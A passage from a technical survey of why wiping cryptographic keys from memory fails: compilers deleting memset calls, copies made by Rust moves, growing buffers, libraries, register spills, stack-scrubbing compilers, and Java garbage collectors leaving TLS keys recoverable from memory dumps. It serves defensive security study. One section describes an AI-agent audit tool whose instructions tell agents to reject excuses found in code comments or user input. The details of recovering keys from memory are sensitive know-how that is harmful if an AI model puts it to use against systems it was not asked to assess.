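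The instrumented compiler also did not report wipes of variables that it had moved into registers, such as five working variables that OpenSSH set to zero after computing a hash. More importantly, it could only report the deletion of a wipe that somebody had written, so a project that wiped nothing would have had zero deletions. If the example service never tries to wipe the server's reply, which contains the data key as text, Clang has nothing to delete and the report stays empty.

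### The cost of keeping wipes

Yang and colleagues also timed the wiping methods on buffers from 4 bytes to 16 kilobytes and found that their speeds differed more than tenfold. On large buffers, speed depended mainly on how much each instruction wrote. The C library's `memset` wrote 16 bytes at a time, OpenSSL's assembly code wrote 8, and a loop through a volatile pointer wrote one. Calling `memset` through a volatile function pointer was as fast as calling it directly. OpenSSL's old method of writing computed values was the slowest, and Tor's bug tracker had a ticket for a faster replacement. On small buffers, speed depended more on whether the compiler had turned the loop into a fixed series of writes. These differences don't matter much for a 32-byte key that the service wipes once, but they would for 140 GB of weights.

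The researchers tested their modified compiler in a separate experiment. It keeps a dead store if three conditions hold: the program writes a constant value, it writes a constant number of bytes, and the only reason to delete the store is that the variable is about to disappear without being read. Programmers don't have to change their code. On SPEC 2006, a standard set of benchmark programs, the results were within 1% of those from the ordinary compiler at the same optimization level, which is about as much as repeated runs of the same program differed.

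Turning off dead-store elimination altogether had almost as little effect on speed. All but one of the benchmark programs ran within 1% of their baseline speed, and the exception ran within 2%. The measurements come from one version of Clang on one server, but they provide little evidence that programs need this optimization to be fast.

By the conditions above, the modified compiler would protect a `memset` of variable length only if it could work out the length in advance. Tarsnap used such a `memset` to wipe a decrypted key. Yang and colleagues considered a more thorough design, in which programmers mark secret variables and the compiler clears them automatically, including any parts it has moved from registers to the stack. They chose the simpler design because it works on existing code.

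### Student firmware in 2023 and 2024

Programmers were still making the same mistake years later. In *We just did not have that on the embedded system*, Ma, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) studied a competition run by MITRE, a US research organization. Teams write secure software for a microcontroller, a small chip with its own processor and memory, and then attack each other's designs. The 2023 task was a remote car key and the 2024 task was an insulin pump. Attackers had physical access to the boards and could read the source code, but not the secrets that the organizers had added.

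Ma and colleagues compiled all 47 entries that reached the attack phase, 20 from 2023 and 27 from 2024, and examined the resulting machine code. In three teams' firmware, the compiler had deleted 5 of 10, 11 of 30 and 2 of 5 `memset` calls. That is 18 of 45, but three teams are too few to give a rate for the whole competition. One function called `memset` three times to clear local buffers, and the compiler removed only the call that wiped the secret AES key, so a developer who checked either of the other two buffers would have found it zeroed.

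Teams that used a library's wiping function did better, and all of their wipes survived. Two used the `volatile`-based function from Monocypher, a small cryptographic library, and two others wrote in Rust and used zeroize. Another team wrote its own function, and its wipes also survived, but the compiler had converted some of them into `memset` calls, which another compiler version might delete.

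The researchers also interviewed 22 participants. Two whose teams had called `memset` at the end of functions did not know that a compiler could remove the call. One of them said, "I didn't think that it would optimize that out," and asked whether the optimization flags were responsible.

Others doubted that wiping was worth the effort. One argued that an attacker who could read arbitrary memory on a microcontroller could also read the firmware, because both are in the same address space. Another had designed the system on the assumption that attackers could dump its memory. The first objection is reasonable if the firmware permanently contains the secret. It is weaker for the example service, which fetches its data key from a server and needs it only while decrypting the file.

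The participants were students working to a deadline and for points, so Ma and colleagues do not claim that the findings fully apply to professional work. However, the competition put security first, which many commercial projects don't. Ma and colleagues recommend that developers use wiping functions from trusted libraries and routinely check the machine code, and that compilers warn when they remove code that may matter for security.

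### Seventeen wiping functions in 1,156 programs

Reading machine code by hand is slow, and someone has to repeat it for each compiler and optimization level. In *Binsec/Rel*, Daniel, Bardin and Rezk (2022) automated this work with a tool that analyzes compiled programs without needing their source code.

An ordinary test runs a program with one particular key. Binsec/Rel treats the secret as an unknown and follows two runs together, with the same public input but possibly different secrets. It uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of equations can hold, to check whether any two secrets could leave different bytes on the stack when the function under test returns. If they could, some information about the secret remains there; otherwise, the wipe works for every possible key on the paths that the tool explored. Deng and Namjoshi proved that no algorithm can always settle this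 kind of question, so Binsec/Rel follows loops only up to a limit.

Daniel and colleagues tested 17 wiping functions with five versions of GCC (5.4 to 10.2) and five of Clang (3.0 to 11.0.1). They used four optimization levels, from `-O0`, which turns optimization off, to `-O3`, the most aggressive. Including extra builds with particular optimizations disabled, they tested 1,156 programs. Eight of the 17 functions left secret data behind in at least one standard build.

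| Wiping function | Builds that left secret data behind |
|---|---|
| Plain loop; `memset` | GCC and Clang at `-O2` and `-O3` |
| `bzero` | GCC and Clang at `-O2` and `-O3`; GCC 7.2 and older also at `-O1` |
| `memset` through a volatile function pointer | GCC at `-O2` and `-O3` |
| `memset` on a pointer to volatile data | GCC and Clang at `-O2` and `-O3` |
| Loop or `memset` using a volatile pointer to ordinary data | GCC at `-O2` and `-O3` |
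| `memset` on a volatile pointer to volatile data | GCC at `-O2` and `-O3` |
| Loop through a pointer to volatile data (two versions) | None |
| Four memory barriers; weak symbols; `explicit_bzero`; `memset_s` | None |

Several of these failures come from putting `volatile` in the wrong place. In C, `volatile char *p` declares the data volatile, while `char *volatile p` declares only the pointer volatile. GCC deleted wipes that used the second form. Daniel and colleagues had not seen that form in real cryptographic code and tested it out of curiosity. Even the correct form fails if the programmer passes the pointer to `memset`, which takes an ordinary pointer, so the qualifier is lost.

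The volatile function pointer failed for a different reason. GCC kept the wipe, but before the call it saved a register containing secret data to the stack (a register spill), and nothing cleared that copy afterwards. Yang and colleagues had rated the same method as effective in practice, and their rating still holds for whether the compiler deletes the wipe, which is what they checked. Daniel and colleagues checked whether the secret was gone, so they could catch a leak caused by the wiping code itself.

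Turning off dead-store elimination made every sample safe in the four Clang versions that could be tested. In GCC, an ordinary `memset` survived only when two optimizations were off. Even then, GCC removed a plain wiping loop, and the register spill remained. No single compiler setting therefore replaces a sound wiping function.

A method that passed these tests can still fail elsewhere. One of the four barriers does not receive the buffer's address, and Clang may ignore it. It worked in every build, but Daniel and colleagues traced this to the way their test program passed the address to other functions, and they still consider the barrier insecure. The builds varied the compiler and the optimization level but not link-time optimization, which defeats weak symbols. The tool also can't analyze programs that allocate heap memory, use several threads or load shared libraries. It could check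 a small function like `load_weights`, with stand-ins for the functions that `load_weights` calls, but not the whole service.

GCC 11.2.1 for ARM processors, a newer compiler than any of these ten, also removed a `memset` that erased a secret key. *CryptoBap* (2023) gives this example in describing a platform for verifying cryptographic protocols in compiled form.

### What bug reports reveal about frequency

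These experiments show that compilers can remove wipes, but not how common the problem is across all software. Bug reports are a poor guide to that. In *Silent Bugs Matter* (2023), Xu, Lu and colleagues spent about 1,500 hours reviewing 4,827 bug reports and patches, and found 122 cases in which a compiler followed the rules of the language but still created a security problem.

Twenty-one of these let sensitive data stay in memory too long or reach memory where it did not belong. This group includes deleted wipes and other leaks, such as uninitialized bytes that the Linux kernel passes to ordinary programs. In one example, kernel developers had to replace `memset` with `memzero_explicit` to clear a hash in the random-number generator.

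Nineteen of the 21 came from the Linux kernel's patch history and two from the bug trackers of GCC and Clang. Compiler developers usually mark such reports as invalid, because the language's rules allow what the compiler did. Xu and colleagues think that users know this and don't bother to file them. Counting only compiler bug reports would therefore make deleted wipes look rare.

The same caution applies to a newer collection, *CISB-Bench* (2026). Pradhan, Saini and colleagues assembled 429 short C programs from the GCC and LLVM bug trackers and confirmed 280 of them as security bugs introduced by a compiler. Only eight concerned the handling of sensitive data. But the collection includes only reports that came with a small self-contained program and passed two rounds of filtering, and the researchers say it is not a sample for estimating prevalence. *High-assurance zeroization* (2023),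 a review of wiping in cryptographic software, calls unsound wiping "a pervasive problem".

Xu and colleagues also surveyed 62 people with an average of seven years' experience in C and found gaps in their knowledge of such security bugs. The researchers think it is unrealistic to expect programmers to know and follow every assumption compilers make, and call for tools that find the affected code automatically.

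### Auditing source, intermediate code and assembly

The security company Trail of Bits offers a tool of this kind for wipes, called *zeroize-audit*. It is an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and audits programs in C, C++ and Rust. It combines ordinary analysis scripts with 11 AI agents that divide up the work. According to skills.sh's *zeroize-audit* (2026), the tool first appeared in that site's directory of add-ons on February 26.

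For `load_weights`, the audit would go roughly like this:

1. Agents read the source and look for sensitive variables, using names, types and any annotations. They would pick out `key`, find the `memset`, and check that it covers all 32 bytes and that no early return skips it.
2. Scripts compile the file to LLVM's intermediate code at `-O0`, `-O1` and `-O2` and compare the versions. If the wipe is present at `-O0` and missing at `-O1`, simple dead-store elimination removed it. If it disappears only at `-O2`, a more aggressive optimization was responsible.
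3. Further scripts examine the assembly code for secret bytes that are still on the stack when the function returns, and for instructions that spill a secret from a register.
4. An agent writes a small program to demonstrate each problem. Other agents run it and check that it really tests the problem in question.

The comparison in the second step is fairly simple because a wipe is still recognizable in the intermediate code. Quarkslab's *A glance at compiler internals* shows an example in which the `memset` that wipes a 64-byte password buffer appears as a single built-in operation, `llvm.memset`. Assembly is harder to read, since the compiler may have turned the same wipe into a few wide writes, but it shows register spills, which do not exist in the intermediate code.

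Trail of Bits sets strict rules of evidence, which make sense for a tool that relies on language models. The agents may not report that a compiler removed a wipe unless they have the two versions of intermediate code to prove it. They need two independent pieces of evidence to call a finding confirmed. If the only evidence is a suspicious variable name, the finding goes on the list for human review. The instructions also tell the agents to reject certain excuses from users or code comments, such as that the compiler won't optimize the wipe away or that the program handles the secret only briefly.

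The sample report in the documentation describes 32 volatile writes that all vanish at `-O2`, which is odd because GCC and Clang kept such writes in experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Daniel and colleagues. Trail of Bits gives no figures for how many lost wipes the audit finds or how often it raises a false alarm.

For C and C++, the audit compiles one source file at a time with Clang. If the service's developers build the release with GCC, a clean audit doesn't cover the program they run. The two compilers treated several wiping functions differently in Daniel and colleagues' tests. The audit can also miss a wipe removed by link-time optimization, which happens after the scripts compare the code. Checking the finished executable avoids both problems.

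Unlike Yang and colleagues' instrumented compiler, zeroize-audit also searches for secrets that the programmer never tried to wipe, and for untracked copies of them. *GnuZero*, a tool presented at a 2026 workshop on secure compilation, also uses a compiler to check for wiping. Zeroize-audit can find only the secrets it recognizes. An agent would probably notice a variable called `key` but might miss a buffer called `reply` that holds the same 32 bytes as text. If the service uses a prebuilt OpenSSL library, the audit has no source code to check for the copies of secrets that OpenSSL makes.

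## Copies that wiping misses in C, C++ and Rust

Even a wipe that survives compilation clears only the copy it targets. The programmer's code, libraries and the compiler make other copies of the secret.

### Passing and moving a key

A function can take an argument by reference, which gives it only the address, or by value, which gives it a copy. C passes arrays as addresses, so `decrypt_file("weights.enc", key)` doesn't copy the key. If a programmer puts the key's 32 bytes in a `struct` and passes that by value, the function gets a second copy, and wiping the original doesn't affect it. Passing a C++ string or vector by value also makes a second copy, usually on the heap.

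A move in Rust gives a value a new owner, for instance when a function returns it, and the compiler then rejects any use of the old variable. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, every move is, at least conceptually, a bitwise copy. The old bytes stay in memory, and the drop handler that wipes the value runs only for its last owner.

benma (2020), a developer of the BitBox02 hardware wallet, ran into this with a 4-byte test key whose drop handler called zeroize. The program printed the key's address three times:

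| Moment | End of the address |
|---|---|
| Creation, in the function that returned the key | `0ba8` |
| Use in `main` | `0c90` |
| Wipe, after `main` passed the key to `drop` | `0c10` |

Returning the key and passing it to `drop` each copied it. Zeroize cleared only the third address, and the program could still read the whole key at the second. benma then stored the key in a `Box`, Rust's pointer to a heap block. Moves now copied only the pointer, so all three addresses matched, and the memory contained zeros at the end. But this check covered only the heap block, so it would have missed any copy left on the stack while the program filled the box.

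Trail of Bits' *Rust memory zeroization* shows how that can happen. Its example uses a type called `Secret`, which wipes itself when dropped. With the data key, the program would look like this:

```rust
let s = Secret { key: fetch_key() };     // the key is on the stack
let stored = Box::new(s);                // leak A: copied to the heap
let tag = mac(stored.key, message);      // leak B: copied for the call
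```

The second line moves the key to the heap and leaves the old bytes on the stack. The third passes the 32 bytes by value to `mac`, a toy function that computes a checksum from a key and a message. The program has made three copies of the key, and the drop handler wipes only the one on the heap.

The copy from leak B would also be hard to find in a memory dump, because `mac` combines each byte of the message with a byte of its own copy of the key. With the 11-byte message that Trail of Bits uses, this changes 11 of the copy's 32 bytes. A search for the exact key would miss this copy, but an attacker who knew the message could reverse the change.

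### What Pin and secrecy prevent

`Pin` is a Rust feature that stops a program from moving a value. If the programmer pins `s` to the stack, the line with leak A no longer compiles, and the drop handler wipes the key where the program created it. Leak B still compiles, because `Pin` prevents moving the whole `Secret` but not copying the array inside it.

The secrecy crate, a Rust package, is stricter. Its type `SecretBox` keeps the secret on the heap, so moving the box copies only a pointer. Code has to call `expose_secret()` to read the key, and printing the box for debugging shows "REDACTED" instead of the key. A programmer can still write `mac(*s.expose_secret(), message)` and create leak B, but a reviewer can find every such place by searching for `expose_secret`.

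`SecretBox::new(Box::new(key))` brings back leak A, because `key` was on the stack first. Trail of Bits recommends `init_with_mut`, which creates the box and then lets the program fill it in place. For the service, this works best if `fetch_key` takes the address of the box's contents and writes the key there. If it returns the key by value, the key may still pass through the stack.

The earlier Rust version of the service avoids leak A in a similar way. It wraps 32 zeros in `Zeroizing` and only then calls `fetch_key` to fill them, so any copy made during the wrapping contains only zeros. The protection ends if someone later returns the wrapped key from a function or stores it in a larger object, because both move it.

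Neither `Pin` nor the `secrecy` crate stops the operating system from writing the key to disk when it swaps memory out or hibernates. For programs that need more certainty, Trail of Bits suggests handling the secret in a separate process and ending that process afterwards.

### How a growing buffer leaves old blocks behind

Keeping a secret on the heap doesn't help if its buffer has to grow. Suppose the key server sends the data key as 64 hexadecimal characters, and the service reads them into a buffer that starts at 16 bytes and doubles whenever it is full:

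| Characters received | What the program does | What the freed block contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | Fills the 16-byte block | |
| 17 | Allocates 32 bytes, copies 16 characters, frees the old block | Characters 1 to 16 |
| 33 | Allocates 64 bytes, copies 32 characters, frees the old block | Characters 1 to 32 |
| 64 | Uses the key and wipes the 64-byte block | |

The wipe succeeds, but two old blocks remain that together hold 48 characters. In general, a buffer that grows from 16 to N bytes by doubling leaves N − 16 bytes in old blocks. The real number may be smaller, since an allocator can sometimes enlarge a block without moving it.

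How much the old blocks reveal depends on the format. Here they contain half the characters and therefore half the key. An attacker would still have to guess the other 128 bits, which is not feasible. If the server used base64, a denser text format, the key would take 44 characters. The old 32-character block would then reveal 24 of the key's 32 bytes, leaving 64 bits to guess, which a well-funded attacker could manage. The worst case is a buffer that receives the key as 32 raw bytes, followed by more data. The first extra byte makes the buffer grow to 64 bytes, and the freed 32-byte block contains the entire key. A flaw in the OpenSSH client in 2016 exposed private keys partly through old buffers like these.

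Calling `zeroize()` on a Rust `Vec` or `String` clears the whole of its current block, including the unused part. It can't clear blocks the value occupied earlier, so RustCrypto advises allocating the buffer's full capacity at the start. If the service reserved room for 64 characters at the start, it would leave no old blocks. This works only if the programmer knows the maximum length and controls the buffer. An HTTP library may already have read the server's reply into its own growing buffer.

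The same thing happens in C with `realloc`, which may move a block without clearing the old one. A C program can avoid this by allocating the new block itself, copying the data, and wiping the old block before freeing it. C++ programmers can give a vector a custom allocator that wipes every block before freeing it, including those left behind when the vector grows.

### Copies inside libraries

A program that handles its own buffers correctly still has to pass the key to a cryptographic library. *High-assurance zeroization*, by Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, examined how popular open-source libraries clear their memory and found that none did it soundly. BearSSL and ring left clearing to the application, while TinyDTLS and NSS relied on plain `memset`. The rest used sounder functions but only in some places, typically in the functions that applications call directly.

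libsodium's code for the ChaCha20 cipher shows why that isn't enough. The outer function stores the key in a structure called `ctx`, calls an inner function to encrypt the data, and then wipes `ctx` with a carefully written function. But the inner function has copied all of `ctx`, including the key, into 16 local variables. Nothing clears those. Arranz Olmos and colleagues wrote a small program with a memory bug and used it to recover keys from the stack after libsodium had returned. OpenSSL's ChaCha20 code had the same problem.

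Neither project considered this a vulnerability, because neither had promised to protect against an attacker who can read the stack. OpenSSL's developers called it missing hardening and said they would probably accept a patch. libsodium's maintainer replied that the project does not aim to overwrite all secrets, and does so only where it is simple and adds little overhead. The maintainer of ring had written that finding every place that needs a wipe was "basically impossible".

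Functions that have nothing to do with cryptography leave copies too. In *What you get is what you C*, Simon, Chisnall and Anderson (2018) followed secret data through OpenSSL, mbedTLS and GnuPG while the programs ran RSA and AES operations. They found that formatting functions such as `printf` and `scanf` often left data on the stack. This matters if the service uses `scanf` to convert the key from text, or prints the key during debugging.

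### Register spills and vector registers

Wiping every variable would still not be enough, because compilers also store data that has no name in the source. When a function needs more registers than the processor has, the compiler spills some values to memory. It also saves registers before some calls and at the start of many functions, because each platform has rules about which registers a function must preserve for its caller.

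Arranz Olmos and colleagues measured the stack use of a function for X25519, a method of agreeing on a key. The variables in the function's source code take up 328 bytes, while GCC 10.2 at `-O3` gave it 464 bytes of stack. Some of the additional 136 bytes are padding, but most contain data that the programmer can't refer to and therefore can't wipe.

*CipherGuard* (2025), a compiler defense against side-channel attacks, found 16 sensitive 8-byte stack slots in one OpenSSL function used for digital signatures. It moves their contents into eight vector registers, two values to a register. *Zebrafix* (2025) also changes the compiler to spill into vector registers, and it prints a warning if there aren't enough of them, so that the developer can check what went to the stack.

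Both methods keep secrets off the stack, but something then has to clear the vector registers. *Verifying Rust Zeroize with Assembly...including portable SIMD* (Draper, 2024) shows how easily a programmer can overlook them. Draper wrote a Rust function that adds two 16-byte vectors and wipes both afterwards, then checked the ARM assembly code to make sure the compiler had kept the wipes. The code set both buffers in memory to zero, but it had also loaded one of the vectors into register `q1` and returned without clearing it. If the vectors had held a data key, those 16 bytes would be half the key.

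A value left in a register can survive wiping, because the next function may save the register to the stack before using it. Linux also saves the registers on the program's stack when it delivers a signal, which interrupts the program when, for example, a timer goes off. If the signal arrives in the middle of decryption, the saved registers may contain key material.

### Clearing the stack after a call

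A program can deal with all of a library's stack copies at once by overwriting the part of the stack that the library used. RustCrypto added a function for this, `zeroize_stack`, in version 1.9.0, according to RustCrypto's *Changelog* (2026). The service would use it like this:

```rust
decrypt_inner(&key, file);          // must remain a separate function
zeroize::zeroize_stack::<65536>();
```

`zeroize_stack` creates an array of 65,536 zeros in the stack space that `decrypt_inner` has just released, overwriting whatever was there. It doesn't clear registers or the heap. It also can't clear its caller's variables, which are in a part of the stack still in use, so it would not remove the stack copy from leak A.

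The method works only if `decrypt_inner` has a stack area of its own. The programmer can mark the function as one that shouldn't be merged into its caller, but the compiler may merge it anyway. RustCrypto therefore describes `zeroize_stack` as "best effort" and advises programmers to inspect the compiled program if best effort isn't enough.

The programmer also has to choose how many bytes of stack to wipe. Wiping too few leaves part of the library's data in memory, and wiping too many can make the program run out of stack, especially on small devices. Libgcrypt's developers base the number on measurements. For new post-quantum algorithms, Kivilinna (2025) measured how much stack each one used when compiled with GCC 14 at `-O2`, added 33%, and rounded up to the next kilobyte. This is sensible, but code built with another compiler or for another processor could use more stack than the margin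 allows.

The Eraser crate for Rust avoids part of the problem by running the library on a newly allocated stack and wiping that whole stack afterwards. The caller has to guess how large the new stack should be, and switching stacks requires assembly code for each type of processor.

### Compilers that clear registers and the stack

The compiler determines which registers and how much stack each function uses, so it can clear them without relying on estimates. Just before a function returns, the GCC and Clang option `-fzero-call-used-regs` zeroes registers that the function is free to overwrite. Programmers can limit it to general-purpose registers or include vector registers. A C version of Draper's function would need the vector registers cleared too. The option doesn't clear values that the function saved to the stack.

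Clearing the stack is harder. Simon and colleagues built it into Clang in 2018. A programmer marks a sensitive function with `__zero_on_return`, and the compiler adds code to clear the stack and registers used by that function and by everything it calls. They tried three designs and timed the first two on MiBench, a set of small benchmark programs:

| Design | How it works | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
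| Function-based | Every function clears its own stack area and registers | 1.86 times slower; 3.39 times with protection for signal handlers |
| Stack-based | Every function records how far the stack has grown, and the marked function clears it once | 2%; 1% if the marked function clears all registers at once |
| Call-graph-based | The compiler works out the greatest possible stack use in advance, and only the marked function has extra code | Only the time needed for the clearing itself |

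The function-based design is slow because nested calls clear the same memory repeatedly. The stack-based design avoids this but adds code to every function, which made the C library 4.9% to 6.6% larger. The call-graph design adds the least code, but the compiler must identify every function that a marked function might call. This design can't handle unlimited recursion, and programmers have to label function pointers.

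Another compiler optimization can prevent the clearing. If function B ends by calling function C, the compiler may save stack space by replacing the call with a jump. C then returns directly to B's caller, skipping any clearing code at the end of B. Simon and colleagues turned this optimization off for the first two designs. They also had to recompile the C library and the compiler's support library, because code compiled without the clearing step could leave secrets on the stack. They published their code, but as far as Arranz Olmos and colleagues knew in 2023, LLVM had never adopted it.

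GCC does have a version of this, called strub, short for stack scrubbing. GCC describes it as cooperation between a marked function and its caller:

1. The caller records the current top of the stack in a variable called the watermark.
2. The marked function moves the watermark whenever it uses more stack.
3. When the caller regains control, it zeroes the stack as far as the watermark.

Oliva (2023), in *Introduce strub*, explained why the caller clears a function's stack area. A function about to return may have no free registers, and it can't clear the place where it saved its caller's registers until it has restored them. Its stack area also has to stay intact while an exception passes through the function, so only the caller can safely clear it afterwards.

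In strub's "at-calls" mode, the caller passes the watermark to the function as an extra argument, so the compiler has to change both the caller and the function. In "internal" mode, the compiler puts the function's code inside a wrapper that does the clearing, and according to GCC's *Stack Scrubbing*, callers stay unmodified. A library can therefore use internal mode to add the protection without forcing applications to recompile.

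The cryptographic library Botan uses internal mode. Botan's *stack_scrubbing.h* (2025) lists only GCC 14 and later as supporting it, which leaves out Clang and the standard Rust compiler. The feature is off unless the library is built with `--enable-stack-scrubbing`, according to Botan's *news.rst*. Version 3.11.1 applies it to three functions, all part of Botan's SHA-256 implementation. A debugger script from Botan confirms that it works there, finding 10,176 zero bytes in the stack area of one of these functions after a call. A service that used this version for AES would get no stack scrubbing for its data key.

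When Oliva answered a question about strub's overhead in 2023, no benchmarks existed for its intended use, which is marking only sensitive functions. The low overhead that Simon and colleagues measured is encouraging, but they used a different compiler and design. Strub also depends on functions that update the watermark. If a marked function calls code from a library compiled without strub, that code may use more stack than the watermark shows, and strub would not wipe the data left beyond it.

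### What the Jasmin proof guarantees

Arranz Olmos and colleagues went further and proved that their compiler for Jasmin leaves nothing behind on the stack. Jasmin is a language for cryptographic code that is close to assembly but has variables, loops and functions. The programmer decides which variables go in registers and which on the stack, and the compiler doesn't move any from registers to the stack on its own.

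Outside programs can call a Jasmin library's export functions but not its internal ones. The compiler adds clearing code only at the end of export functions, where control returns to the application. That code clears the stack used by the export function and all the internal functions it called.

The compiler calculates how much to clear by adding up the sizes of the stack areas along each chain of calls. In one example, an internal function needs 1 byte for a variable and 8 for its return address, and the compiler rounds these 9 bytes up to 16. The export function that calls it needs 4 bytes, rounded up to 8. The total is 24 bytes, so three 8-byte writes clear it. The clearing code doesn't distinguish secret data from public data.

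The theorem compares memory before and after a call to an export function. It covers every address `p` that is not part of the memory the source program can legitimately use:

```
after[p] = before[p]   or   after[p] = 0
```

The compiled routine puts its stack data only at such addresses. After the call, each of them contains either zero or the value it held before the routine started, so an attacker who reads them learns nothing new from the call. Arranz Olmos and colleagues checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. They also tested the compiled library by filling the stack with pseudorandom bytes, calling each function, and confirming that the area was then all zeros. The compiler can also clear registers, which they checked by reading the assembly code.

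The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The program must be safe, meaning for example that it never writes outside its arrays.
- It can't use recursion, because the compiler has to know the maximum stack size in advance.
- Jasmin has to compile the whole routine, including every function it calls.
- The steps that read the source text and print the final assembly code have to be correct, since the proof doesn't cover them.

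Some processors also guess which instructions come next, and an attacker who can influence these guesses may get the processor to skip the clearing loop temporarily. The compiler can add an instruction that blocks this, or write out every clearing step without a loop. Arranz Olmos and colleagues argue that this preserves existing protections against such attacks, but they did not verify that claim in Coq.

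They applied the method to Libjade, a library written in Jasmin, and timed six cryptographic algorithms on an Intel desktop processor. These are some of the results for the faster version of each algorithm:

| Operation | Processor cycles without clearing | Added by a loop | Added by written-out steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20, 128 bytes | 372 | 23.12% | 6.99% |
| ChaCha20, 16 KiB | 19,076 | 0.15% | 0.36% |
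| Poly1305, 128 bytes | 172 | 32.56% | 6.98% |
| Poly1305, 16 KiB | 8,422 | 1.09% | 0.55% |
| X25519 | 98,334 | 0.10% | −0.03% |
| Kyber768 decapsulation | 44,294 | 1.45% | 1.04% |

The largest percentage, for Poly1305 on a short message, amounts to only 56 cycles. Clearing takes a fixed time, so its share shrinks as messages get longer. If the service decrypted a 140 GB file in large pieces, clearing would add negligible time. But AES, the cipher in the example, was not among the six algorithms. Version 2025.06.3 of the Jasmin compiler still included stack clearing.

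### Why the proof stops at the library

The service could switch to ChaCha20 and call a Jasmin routine to decrypt the weights. When the routine returned, its part of the stack would contain no new data. But as with a FIPS module, the guarantee doesn't cover the caller's memory, which here holds `key`, the server's reply and the decrypted weights. The theorem excludes this memory because the source program can legitimately use it, and Arranz Olmos and colleagues make the caller responsible for wiping it.

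Extending the theorem to the whole service would mean writing the service in Jasmin, which isn't realistic because it needs network connections, heap buffers whose size depends on the file, and libraries in other languages. An ordinary C or Rust compiler builds the code around the Jasmin routine, and it can spill the key to the stack before the call. A signal could also interrupt the routine and make Linux save the routine's registers on the stack, possibly beyond the area that the routine clears. The theorem doesn't rule out this copy because it covers only what the routine itself writes.

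*Robust Constant-Time Cryptography* (Kolosick, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboCop, a newer compiler that generates a version of a cryptographic library tailored to the program that will use it. It protects more than 540 library routines from applications with memory-disclosure bugs, with an overhead generally below 2%. RoboCop generates only the library, so the service's developers would still have to find and wipe the copies of the data key that their own code makes.

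## Memory dumps of garbage-collected programs

A C or Rust program controls where its secrets are stored, even if the compiler makes extra copies. In Java, C# and Go, the language runtime manages the heap with a garbage collector, which reclaims the memory of objects the program can no longer use. Some collectors also move objects still in use by copying them to new addresses. A Java version of the example service could therefore overwrite its data key correctly and still leave copies that no Java code can reach.

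### How a moving collector leaves old copies

HotSpot, the runtime in Oracle's Java and OpenJDK, sorts objects by age. New objects go into an area called Eden. Those that survive a collection move to one of two survivor spaces, and long-lived objects end up in the tenured space. Suppose the service keeps its data key in a 32-byte array called `key`:

1. The service allocates the array in Eden and fetches the key into it.
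2. Eden fills up with other objects, so a collection starts. The collector follows references from the program's variables and finds that the array is still in use.
3. The collector copies the array to a survivor space and updates the variable `key` to refer to the new address.
4. It marks all of Eden as free but doesn't clear it, because clearing takes time. The first copy of the data key is still there.
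5. Later collections move the array to the other survivor space and eventually to the tenured space. Each move can leave another copy.
6. The service finishes decrypting and calls `Arrays.fill(key, (byte) 0)`, which overwrites only the current copy.

Java code can't write to an address of its choice, so the service can't clear the old copies itself. *Present but unreachable* (Pridgen, Garfinkel and Wallach, 2017) reports that they disappear only when new objects overwrite them, which may never happen. A C program that enlarges a buffer with `realloc` can also leave old copies behind, but the programmer can see that call and replace it, while a Java programmer can't see when the collector will move an array.

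HotSpot's newer collector, G1, divides the heap into many regions. It empties the regions with the most garbage by copying their live objects elsewhere, which also leaves the old bytes behind. Go's collector does not move heap objects, but the Go runtime copies the stack of a goroutine (a lightweight thread) to a larger block when the stack runs out of room.

### Strings and the delay before collection

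The service might receive the data key as a `String` instead of an array, since many Java libraries would return the key server's reply that way. Java strings are immutable, like Python's strings and bytes objects. The program can drop its reference to the string by setting the variable to `null`, but it can't overwrite the characters, which stay in memory until the collector reclaims the string and the runtime reuses the space.

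The security company Include Security measured the first part of this delay in *Immutable Strings in Java*, published in November 2025. Its test program starts four threads. Each creates a secret string, drops its reference to the string, and then allocates a block of memory about once a second so that the collector will eventually run. The program uses a weak reference, which doesn't keep an object alive, to detect when the collector has reclaimed the string. Reclaiming it took between 12 and 358 seconds, depending on the size of the blocks.

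In the run with 62,500-byte blocks, the collector reclaimed all four strings within about a second of each other, after nearly six minutes. By then, the threads had allocated roughly 90 MB between them. The delay therefore seems to depend mainly on how fast the program fills its memory. A server might take less than a second to allocate 90 MB when busy and hours when idle.

The experiment measured the time until the strings were collected, but their characters can remain in memory after that. Include Security also showed that the strings were readable with Java's heap-dump tool. That tool lists objects, so it can't show old bytes in space that the collector has vacated. Finding those bytes requires a raw memory dump.

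### TLS keys in the Java heap

Pridgen and colleagues searched raw memory for keys from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Their Java client made thousands of connections to a web server that recorded the secrets of each session. They then dumped the memory of the client's whole virtual machine and searched it for those secrets, so they could find a key wherever it was. The table shows results for HotSpot's simpler Serial collector, with a client that kept up to 80% of the heap in use:

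| Heap size | TLS sessions | Keys recovered, plain socket client | Keys recovered, Apache HTTP client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 MiB | 5,000 | 489 | 286 |
| 1 GiB | 5,000 | 1,059 | 499 |
| 2 GiB | 10,000 | 1,845 | 929 |
| 4 GiB | 10,000 | 3,177 | 1,608 |
| 8 GiB | 15,000 | 4,786 | 3,008 |
| 16 GiB | 30,000 | 9,058 | 5,354 |

With the plain socket client, the researchers recovered keys for about a tenth of the sessions on the smallest heap and nearly a third on heaps of 4 GiB or more. A larger heap fills more slowly, so old data lasts longer. Shrinking the heap would make the runtime reuse memory sooner but would also slow the program.

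For each session they recovered, the researchers found one or two copies of the pre-master secret, from which both sides derive the other keys, and three or four copies of the derived keys. Not all of these copies came from the moving collector, because Java's own cryptographic code also cloned byte arrays and didn't clear the clones. The study doesn't separate the two causes, so it doesn't show how much of the key material the collector copied.

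Pridgen and colleagues then changed HotSpot to zero dead objects during a collection, the old location of each object it moved, and unused heap space afterwards. Keys still turned up outside the Java heap, so they also cleared memory that the runtime allocated for its own use. In a second modified version, they added wipes to Java's cryptographic and TLS libraries. They tested both on a 4 GiB heap and ran the collector before each dump. These are the average numbers of keys they recovered under high memory pressure:

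| Client | Ordinary HotSpot | HotSpot with clearing | Clearing plus library wipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain socket | 1,202 | 371 | 387 |
| Apache HTTP with Oracle's TLS library | 3,052 | 944 | 1,010 |
| Apache HTTP with the Bouncy Castle library | 1,671 | 406 | 375 |

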